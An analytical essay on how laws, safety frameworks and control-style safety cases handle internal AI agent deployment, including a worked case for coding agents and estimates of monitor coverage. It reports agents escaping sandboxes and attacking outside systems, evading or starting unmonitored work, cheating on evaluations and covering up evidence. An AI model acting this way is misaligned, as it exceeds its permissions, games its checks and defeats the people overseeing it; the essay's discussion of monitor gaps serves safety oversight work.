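California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Whether the law applies does not depend on how widely a developer uses a model.

Internal use affects what the developer must write and report. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others, so it treats internal use separately. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. Every three months,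 or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

These are mostly duties to assess and disclose. The law does not define "extensively" or require a summary to state the number of agents, their running time or their permissions. A developer could describe its internal risk as low without giving the office any figures to check that claim against.

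The duty to act comes from California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state therefore enforces whatever the company has written. If a framework limited agents to 100 unmonitored hours a month on training systems, exceeding that limit could break the law, but the state would have little to enforce if the framework promised only to consider the scope of a deployment. This gives companies a reason to avoid writing precise thresholds.

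New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final agreement dropped that clause, which could have covered exposure because whether a model's risk is reasonable might depend on how it is deployed.

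### How well frameworks define their thresholds

Safety frameworks also lack numbers in areas other than exposure. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

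Almost all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate, and most failed to specify the capability at which they would pause development. Without a number for tolerable risk, a company can't work out how many agent-hours would exceed it, which makes exposure limits hard to set too.

The scores depend on which criteria the reviewers chose, and they rate only written frameworks, so a company with a vague framework might still be careful in practice. The review also predates the 2026 versions of Google's and Anthropic's policies. Anthropic has since moved further from fixed rules because it considers a list of controls written in advance too rigid for models that don't yet exist. It now asks for a convincing argument instead, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as one.

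### The case for governing internal deployment

The internal-use clauses in these rules address a concern that Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research raised in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They argued that developers would use the most advanced systems themselves before anyone else could, but that there seemed to be no rules for that period. They feared that a misaligned system could corrupt later models, and that a small group could use advanced systems to gain power without outsiders noticing.

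They made four main proposals. Frameworks should cover internal systems, with tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended goals) and controls on what those systems can do. Companies should have policies that specify who may use a system internally and for what. A technical team and an oversight board should supervise the system's deployment. Governments should receive enough information to prepare for an emergency.

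Rules for the internal use of AI models now exist. California requires summaries of internal risk, Google must approve high-risk internal uses of models that have reached certain levels, and OpenAI reviews a model before its staff can use it for practical work. Usage policies are the most important part still missing. A policy that listed each permitted use could also cap the number of agents and specify their permissions, so exceeding either would require a new decision.

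Developers can reasonably object to detailed rules of this kind because research changes daily, and formally reviewing every new permission could take a lot of time and add little safety. Leaked reports to governments could also expose secrets. These are reasons to limit reviews to the most dangerous access, such as the power to change training systems, and to report totals instead of the details of experiments.

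The following table compares the rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Framework or law | How exposure counts | Number for exposure | Resulting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Considered after a model reaches a capability level; high-risk internal uses then need approval | None | Assess; add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Reliance and access are part of the misalignment threshold | None | Assess and publish; a strong safety argument is a recommendation |
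| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Large-scale internal use is part of one trigger, for models with High cyber capability | None | Add misalignment safeguards |
| OpenAI, three-stage account | Access considered with capability at each stage | None | Pass a safety review before the next stage |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Users, autonomy and tools can help bring a model under the Act's heaviest duties | 10,000 business users, for one criterion | Assess and reduce risk after designation |
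| EU Code of Practice | Listed as a source of risk; optional in tiers and trigger points | None | Assess; proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Extensive internal use requires a review of safeguards | None | Assess and report; follow the published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, main duties from January 2027 | No exposure threshold | None | Publish a framework; report incidents |

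## Safety cases written for one deployment

The frameworks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI set no maximum number of agents, but a developer can set one for a single deployment in a safety case, an argument that a system is safe. Such an argument applies only "in a given context", according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases.

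### What a case contains

Suppose a council wants to open an old bridge to lorries. The council claims that lorries can cross safely. It argues that the bridge can carry 200 tonnes and that four full lorries weigh 176. Its evidence comes from tests of the steel and a survey of the foundations. It also assumes that no more than four lorries will be on the bridge at once. If lorries start queuing on the bridge, the safety case no longer shows that it is safe, even though the tests are still valid.

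Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four grounds on which a developer could argue that an AI system is safe:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A coding agent might be too weak to sabotage a training run even if nobody watched it.
- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as a sandbox, a monitor and human review.
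- Trustworthiness: the system could do great harm but behaves as its developer wants.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues list these arguments in the order developers would need them as AI becomes more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains why the first two, inability and control, should eventually fail. An inability argument depends on the model being weak. A control argument does too, because the developer tests its safeguards by having people attack them, and must then claim that the model could not attack them any better. That claim is hard to defend once the model's skill is close to a human expert's.

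### Why a control case needs a stated deployment

Whether safeguards are good enough depends on how much work they must handle and what they protect. One careful reviewer may be enough for ten agents but not for a thousand, and a slow alarm may be adequate until an agent can do permanent damage in a minute. A developer that argues its system is safe because of its controls must therefore specify the deployment as well as the model. In Clymer and colleagues' method, the developer defines the whole AI system and the deployment decision, and later justifies its assumptions about the deployment.

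A single model may need several safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "deployment" to cover both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain tasks, and notes that deployment has many degrees. A case for an agent that repairs tests would not cover the same model managing the training cluster.

### A skeleton case for a coding agent

Suppose a developer wants to use an internal coding agent under these limits:

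| Term | Limit |
|---|---|
| Instances | At most 10 at once, including sub-agents |
| Permissions | Edit one project and run its tests in a sandbox; no internet, no cluster credentials, no contact with other instances |
| Monitoring coverage | Every action; an agent stops if its monitor does |
| Response time | At most one hour from a suspicious action to stopping all ten agents |
| Harm ruled out | An unauthorised change to the next model or its training, with at most a 3 per cent chance |

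An hour is a realistic response time. OpenAI has a 30-minute target for alerts and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The developer's argument has seven steps:

1. An agent has no direct route to the training cluster. It would have to escape the sandbox or get a harmful change past the person who merges its work. The evidence is a list of every credential within its reach and a test of the sandbox.
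2. An engineer reads each change properly. Ten agents propose about 30 changes a day, which take 15 minutes each, or seven and a half hours in all.
3. The monitor checks every action. At 45 actions an hour per agent, it handles 450 an hour.
4. Staff can investigate every alert in time. If one action in 1,000 raises an alert, there are about 11 a day.
5. An hour is too short for an agent to reach the cluster from inside the sandbox.
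6. At most 0.3 per cent of attempts would succeed. Skilled testers made 1,000 attempts, steering one copy of the model for an hour each time, and the safeguards stopped every attempt and raised an alert. By the rule of three, the true rate of failure is below 3 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence.
7. Even if all ten agents made an attempt before staff could stop them, the chance that any succeeded would be at most 10 × 0.3 per cent, or 3 per cent.

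The last step doesn't require an estimate of how often the model misbehaves, which is the main advantage of a control case. The developer assumes the worst case, in which every agent tries. It can do so because it ends the deployment after the first confirmed attempt, so the agents can't try again. The 3 per cent limit holds even if the agents share a fault, because the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

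A developer that completes *n* trials without a failure and accepts a risk *R* can run at most *nR*/3 instances. With 1,000 trials and an accepted risk of 3 per cent, the limit is ten instances.

### A hundred times the agents, and a password

Now suppose the developer raises the limit to 1,000 instances and gives them credentials for the training cluster. The two changes undermine different steps:

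| Step | With 1,000 instances | With cluster credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No direct route to the cluster | Holds | Fails |
| 2. An engineer reads each change | Fails without about 94 reviewers | Holds, but agents can avoid the review |
| 3. The monitor checks every action | Holds if its capacity grows a hundredfold | Fails unless it also covers the cluster |
| 4. Staff investigate alerts in time | Fails without about eight people always on duty | Holds if the alert rate stays the same |
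| 5. An hour is too short for harm | Holds if the agents stay isolated | Fails |
| 6. At most 0.3 per cent of attempts succeed | Holds if the other safeguards keep up | Fails, because testers had no credentials |
| 7. The total risk is at most 3 per cent | Fails | Fails |

With 1,000 instances, the sum in step 7 comes to 300 per cent, which gives no assurance. If each agent independently had the maximum 0.3 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95 per cent.

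The developer could fix most of the problems caused by the extra agents by hiring reviewers and buying more computing for the monitor. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored, so monitoring 1,000 agents might cost as much as running another 200. Step 7 is harder to fix, because bringing the risk back to 3 per cent would require 100,000 clean trials, or about fifty years of full-time work for one tester.

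The credentials would invalidate the case even for ten agents. An agent that could log in to the cluster might alter a training run or delete saved models within minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had plenty of time to act, though it built the monitoring after it knew what the agents had done. The time available to respond also depends on access, because agents that already had the passwords they wanted would not have needed those 30 hours.

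To address this problem, the developer could give the agents a separate account that can start small test jobs but can't touch saved models or other people's runs. More reviewers or a larger monitor would not solve it. After changing the account, the developer would have to rewrite step 1 and repeat the trials.

### When the case expires

The developer can work out when its case expires by asking what would make each step false:

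- An eleventh instance starts, or the agents propose more than 30 changes a day.
- An agent gains a new credential, tool, network connection or way to contact other agents.
- An agent acts without monitoring.
- Staff take longer than an hour to stop the agents, in a drill or a real incident.
- The developer replaces or retrains the model, or changes the monitor or the sandbox.
- An agent makes a confirmed attempt, or a tester finds a way past the safeguards.
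- A fixed period passes, such as 90 days, in case something changed that nobody noticed.

Software can enforce some of these limits by refusing to start the eleventh agent or issue a new password. Others depend on people to record their response times and report changes to the sandbox. Until it has a new safety case, the developer has to return to the old limits or, if the evidence itself has failed, stop the agents. A growth trigger, in contrast, only requires a new assessment.

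The developer should also measure its response time from the agent's action, because an alert may come late or not at all. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that outside contractors had unauthorised access to Anthropic's systems for several weeks, including two weeks when they could use the unreleased model Mythos Preview. Anthropic ended the access 90 minutes after learning of it from an outsider.

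### Anthropic's risk reports

The closest published examples are Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models will sabotage its work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice for future obligations under the company's policy. They concluded that the risk from the models deployed in summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. METR read the unredacted report and agreed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied its conclusion to future models within a stated scope, so a model outside that scope would need a new assessment.

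These reports rely heavily on arguments that the model is trustworthy. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, argues that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous aims and that tests found none. It also makes an inability argument, that the model could not have undermined those tests. Control plays a smaller part. According to the newsletter savvymonk, Anthropic reported that automated monitoring covered at least 10 per cent of prompts for most employees, and that it had not tested the monitoring system end to end.

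Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more elaborate argument, with eight claims about misalignment that combine three of Clymer and colleagues' grounds. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, concerns inability. Claims 2 to 4 concern trustworthiness, and include the claim that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Claims 5 and 6 concern control. If such hidden misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends mainly on there being no such misalignment, and the report is not a control safety case.

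The August report distinguishes customers' use from Anthropic's own internal use, which Anthropic considers more likely to lead to catastrophic harm. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which matters because a quick response helps most when staff can undo the damage. But none of the eight claims specifies a maximum number of agents or a list of permissions. The conclusions cover a set of models across the company, so a large increase in use would not automatically invalidate them.

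Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, released earlier in 2026, comes closer to specifying when its conclusions would no longer hold. It has a section on observations that could change the assessment and another on how far the reasoning extends to future models. It also analyses six routes to disaster, including hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data, and agents that keep running inside the company without authorisation. A developer could state which permissions would make each route possible.

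Anthropic also found that a safeguard it relied on had failed. Clubic reports that filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. A setting intended for internal use had disabled both the filters and the record of their alerts. About 50,000 contractors had access to these platforms, and about 133 million exchanges went unfiltered. Anthropic reviewed the exchanges and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. It concluded that similar undiscovered problems were more likely than it had thought, and raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

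This gap concerned misuse, but it would have been just as serious in a control case for agents, because the skeleton's third step would have been false for eleven months while the developer still believed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the August report also discloses an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A developer should therefore send harmless test signals through its monitor every day and stop the agents if any signal fails to raise an alert.

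### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that any frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only with structured safety documentation. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

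The journalist 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process:

1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
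4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time allowed.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company begins its plan to pause all affected runs.

The last rule is a broad expiry condition, because a problem only has to cast doubt on the safety case to trigger it. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents did, and wants the leader in charge of a run to be accountable for its safety case.

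The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. This gap is smaller than it may seem because models already act through tools during training and testing. July's attack began in an evaluation, and September's escape to the internet happened in a training run. But a safety case for training in a sandbox can't justify giving the finished model access to staff messages and company code. OpenAI handles that access through separate reviews at each stage.

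Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines a great improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would count any attempt to do harm as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. The skeleton case needs a similar rule, because a company that ignored blocked attempts would let the agents keep trying.

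By November, OpenAI counted safety cases among its new processes and said that its stricter requirements were slowing the release of models.

### When tests differ from real use

A model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly once deployed. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before giving the model to agents across the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

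A model's ability to recognise tests weakens a control case less than a trustworthiness case. If a model recognises a test and behaves well, its developer may wrongly conclude that it is trustworthy. In the skeleton's trials, testers tell the model to attack, so good behaviour would not count as success. The trials could still give misleading results if the model deliberately attacked badly or could find a method the testers had missed.

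Developers can't remove this doubt, but they can limit how much depends on it. A first safety case could cover ten agents for two weeks, and the records from those weeks could support a second case for thirty. As with any limited release, developers would learn more about ordinary accidents than about an agent waiting for a chance to cause harm, but they would also learn whether alerts reach the right people in time.

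### Doubt that the numbers leave out

The skeleton's 3 per cent accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of trials, and leaves out the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one of its assumptions is false, perhaps because the agents can communicate after all, and that harm would then be 50 per cent likely. The total risk is 0.9 × 3 per cent + 0.1 × 50 per cent, or 7.7 per cent. Most of that risk comes from the possible false assumption, and more trials of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

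Anthropic mostly expresses its confidence in words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". This avoids false precision, but two readers could agree that a risk is "low" while having very different figures in mind. Numbers also make it easier to see which assumption matters most. In this example, the developer would do better to check that the agents are isolated than to run another thousand trials.

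Even without a trustworthy total, a case can show that a particular change needs new evidence, as the cluster credentials did.

### Developers judging their own work

A company that wants to deploy a model also writes the safety case for it, and may choose the most favourable tests and assumptions. OpenAI's dissenting reports and individual vetoes should help, but everyone involved works for the company. Mowshowitz would like members of the board and technical staff to also be able to stop a run.

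Outside reviewers have sometimes publicly disagreed with developers' conclusions. Anthropic's first company-wide *Risk Report*, of February 2026, concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more positive about the argument on Opus 4.6. It judged the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have improved parts of it.

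Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal August report, which limited what they could judge. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

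Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment, with access to many internal messages, documents and code. After 24 minutes, it found the section honest overall. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it also called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the removal of an informative incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair. The review resembles an argument from deference, but Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, and a misaligned model might have reason to approve the report. Its criticisms are more useful than its approval because people can check them.

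OpenAI has since given outsiders a larger role. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four assessors in November, partly to complement its safety cases. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months testing claims such as that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be left out, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

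### Cases that go out of date

Anthropic's mid-August report covered models as they stood on 15 July. Jurkovic and colleagues' review followed on 20 October, 97 days after that date. Anthropic had released newer models by then. Its internal use would have more than quadrupled in those 97 days if it had grown as fast as OpenAI's use per researcher did between May and October.

At that rate of growth, a safety case that allowed for twice the current number of agents would expire after about six weeks. The August report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic publishes a new one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A company couldn't rewrite and review a document that long every six weeks and would be tempted to copy most of the old one without checking it.

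A developer could keep a short case for each deployment and revise only the steps that a change affects. If the developer goes from ten agents to twenty, it needs a second reviewer and another thousand clean trials, but it can reuse the evidence that the sandbox works. A new model would require far more new evidence, since every trial used the old one. The developer could also prepare a case for fifty agents while it is still running ten. If it can't produce the evidence as fast as it wants to add agents, it has to add them more slowly.

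## Tracking exposure in practice

A safety case for ten agents is valid only while the developer can tell that there are ten. Limits on agent-hours and permissions also depend on a record that includes every agent. Keeping that record is easy when an agent does all its work on one platform, but agents often pass work to other agents, machines and accounts.

### Following one agent

At nine on a Monday morning, an engineer at an AI company asks an agent on the company's main platform to compare two ways of cleaning training data. The platform records the engineer's name, the model and the start time, and closes the session at five. By Thursday evening, that one request has used 150 agent-hours:

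| What happens | Agent-hours | What the platform records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works until the session closes | 8 | All 8 hours |
| It starts five sub-agents, which work for six hours each | 30 | Nothing, because it logs only sessions that people open |
| It leaves another agent to watch a job on the cluster for three days | 72 | Nothing, because the session has closed |
| Two more agents check the results on rented cloud machines for 20 hours each | 40 | Nothing, though a bill arrives at the end of the month |

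The platform has recorded about 5 per cent of the total. The company could record most of the rest by giving every sub-agent its own identifier, linked to the identifier of the agent that started it. The cluster could reject any job without one and keep counting until the job ends. Finance staff could match each cloud bill to a registered agent.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which OpenAI monitored an agent but not the new deployment that the agent had started. OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

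Shared credentials cause a different error, because the work appears in the record under the wrong name. If the five sub-agents use the engineer's login, the cluster's log shows one person doing 30 hours of work in a day, which someone might notice. If eight engineers and twenty agents share a team password, nobody can tell from the log who did what. The company also can't withdraw one agent's access without locking out the whole team. And when an agent approves a change through an engineer's account, the log wrongly shows that a human approved it.

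### Customers and open weights

A developer knows less about agents that its customers run. If it serves the model from its own computers, it can count the tokens and see which tools the model calls, but it usually can't see what those tools are connected to. An instruction to delete old records looks the same whether it goes to a test database or a hospital's. The developer also can't be sure that a person approves the instruction before the customer's software carries it out, so Anthropic had to infer human involvement from context when it studied its customers' agents.

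Developers could ask their largest customers to report how many agents they run and which irreversible actions those agents can take alone. Their answers would depend on their own records, which may have the same gaps as the developers'. A customer that uses models from three companies would also have to report to all three before anyone could add up its total.

When anyone can download and run a model, as with open-weight models, the developer can't measure its use from token counts or billing records. Download figures are little help, since one copy could run a thousand agents or sit unused. The developer also can't withdraw the model if use grows too fast. An exposure limit therefore has to apply before release, and the cautious assumption is that exposure will be high from the first day.

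### How much OpenAI's monitor could see

Developers lack a full view even of their own agents. David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research spent 21 July to 11 August 2026 examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misalignment. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They had access to OpenAI's code, its internal documents and the monitor's settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

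According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, METR estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. The estimate covers the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during METR's visit.

If traffic is proportional to running time, the monitor missed between 60,000 and 250,000 of every million agent-hours. These figures depend heavily on that assumption. At the lower estimate of coverage, a quarter of traffic was unseen. If the unseen agents produced twice as much traffic per hour as the others, they would account for only 143,000 of every million hours, or 400,000 if they produced half as much.

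Coverage was far better for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) puts it at 99.2 per cent for internal Codex agents, which leaves 8,000 hours in every million unmonitored. Most of the unmonitored traffic must therefore have come from other sources. If Codex produced half of all traffic, between 11 and 49 per cent of the other half was unmonitored. This range is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same models, but it shows how a company could truthfully report coverage of over 99 per cent for its best-known agent while missing a large part of its total traffic.

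The range would also make a fixed limit hard to enforce. The developer in the earlier example allowed 100 unmonitored hours a month for agents that can change training systems, and its 500 such agents ran for 365,000 hours. At 94 per cent coverage, the unmonitored hours would be 219 times the limit, and at 75 per cent they would be more than 900 times the limit.

Monitors can miss harmful actions even in the traffic they cover. Suppose a monitor recognises 80 per cent of the harmful actions it examines. With 94 per cent coverage it would catch about 75 per cent of all harmful actions, and with 75 per cent coverage it would catch 60 per cent. These figures assume that harmful actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, but a small unmonitored share can contain most of the danger if it includes the riskiest tests. The assumption failed in July, when the Hugging Face attack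 began in cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*.

OpenAI responded that the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards as it expanded the system. It told the two researchers that it had fixed every problem affecting the safeguards in use, but CNA reports that they have not verified this. On 29 October, OpenAI said that it now monitored all internal Codex traffic. It said it also monitored every evaluation, reinforcement learning run and tool-use environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors "most" workloads for a wider group, the models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This is probably an improvement on July, but "most" could mean 60 per cent or 99 per cent.

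### Permissions on paper

A developer may count every agent and still be wrong about what those agents can reach. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations from misconfigured tests. A list of permissions for such a test would normally include only the practice systems built for it, so the list would have been wrong even though nobody had decided to give the models more access.

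Any threshold that relies on permission records can miss access that staff don't know they have granted. A company that sorts its deployments into low and high exposure by what its staff believe they have granted might place a test with a faulty barrier in the low category, even if the staff filled in the form honestly.

Developers can guard against this by also recording the systems that agents connect to. If a connection is not on the list of permissions, either the list or the barrier is wrong. Staff should also check the barrier before each test by trying to reach a harmless outside address that they control. Both checks can miss problems, since an agent might have access for months before using it, and staff might try the one route that is closed while others are open.

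### Learning too late

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face attack. The site was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The hack happened in June 2026, OpenAI learned of it in August, and reports appeared in September.

A company that estimated its agents' accident rate in July would have left this event out. It would also have applied the estimate to a growing fleet. Between May and October, OpenAI's agent use per researcher rose at a rate that would multiply it by about 2.6 in two months. By the time a company learns of an incident, it may have more than twice as many agents with the same fault.

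Reviews of old records may reveal more incidents. In October, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activities over recent months and notifying organisations whose systems the agents had affected. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that number, and it depends on what the state counts as an incident.

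Live monitoring can greatly shorten the delay between an agent's action and the moment somebody understands it. Business Today reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Developers could publish the delay alongside their incident counts, since a low count means little if the typical delay is two months.

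### Reasons to count high or low

Companies that want their staff to use AI may set usage targets. If the target is 100 agent-hours per engineer per week, an engineer who has used only 60 by Friday could leave a few agents running unnecessary file checks over the weekend, which would raise the count without producing any more useful work.

Those extra hours are still exposure, because the idle agents have real permissions and could misuse them. But they make the accident rate misleading. Ten accidents in a million hours of ordinary work is one per 100,000 hours. If staff add a million hours of nearly idle running, the rate appears to fall by half. A developer that used the lower rate to plan another million hours of ordinary work would expect five accidents and get ten.

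A safety threshold would instead encourage companies to underreport exposure. A company approaching its limit could stop counting sub-agents separately, describe some agents as "automated scripts", or move work to a subsidiary. Managers wouldn't need to lie, since each change could have a plausible technical reason. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over misalignment safeguards showed how much loose wording leaves open to interpretation, and a company facing a costly requirement has a reason to read it narrowly.

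A company may want to report a high count to investors and a low one to regulators. A law could require it to give both the same figure, calculated by the same published method. Leaving out sub-agents to lower the count for regulators would then also make the company look less advanced to investors.

Agents could also distort the figures, especially if they write the usage reports. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's measure of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. At a minimum, agents should not be able to edit the logs a developer uses to count them.

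### Four ways to check the figures

Outsiders could check a developer's exposure figures in four ways, each with its own blind spots:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | Company-wide totals for hours, permissions and monitoring | Anything the company failed to record or chose to leave out |
| Embedded evaluators | How the company produces its records, and what staff know about the gaps | Anything outside the agreed scope, and changes after the evaluators leave |
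| Audit | Whether a sample of records matches independent evidence | Activity that appears in none of the lists the auditor samples |
| Compute accounting | Use of the company's chips that no registered agent explains | Permissions, and agents on other companies' chips |

Reports take the least effort and cover the most. Outside reviewers also rely on them for much of their information. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access to the model and updated answers to a questionnaire about its main safety claims. Such answers can be no more reliable than the company's records, but written answers at least give later investigators specific claims to test.

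Evaluators who work inside the company can find out where its records come from. Rein and Kaufman used a dozen interviews and a look at the code to estimate monitoring coverage, which no outsider could have worked out from OpenAI's publications. But their estimate still spanned 19 percentage points and applied to a single date. An exposure threshold would need a new estimate at least every few months. A developer could produce these more easily if its software logged which work the monitor had examined.

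An auditor can check whether a company's register of agent jobs is complete by sampling. If 5 per cent of jobs are missing from the register, a random sample of 60 jobs has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. To find a gap of 1 per cent with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 300. The sample has to come from a separate source, such as the cluster's own job list or the cloud bills, because a sample drawn from the register can't include jobs that are missing from it.

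### Access, independence and secrecy

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire disappointed many safety researchers. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

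These limits would matter a great deal when checking exposure. If a team runs its agents on a forgotten cloud account, that is more likely to be learned from an engineer than from a log, and the engineer might mention it on Slack long before telling an official visitor.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if OpenAI can approve the researchers in many cases or set different terms for each group. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the terms it describes are public. Mowshowitz thinks more highly of the assessors and their projects. His main complaint is that they get far less access than Altman promised, and he adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

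None of the four projects counts OpenAI's agents or permissions. METR will begin with misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of alignment tests. A second, broader METR study of monitoring could update the coverage estimate, but as of November METR and OpenAI had agreed to it only provisionally and had not settled its scope.

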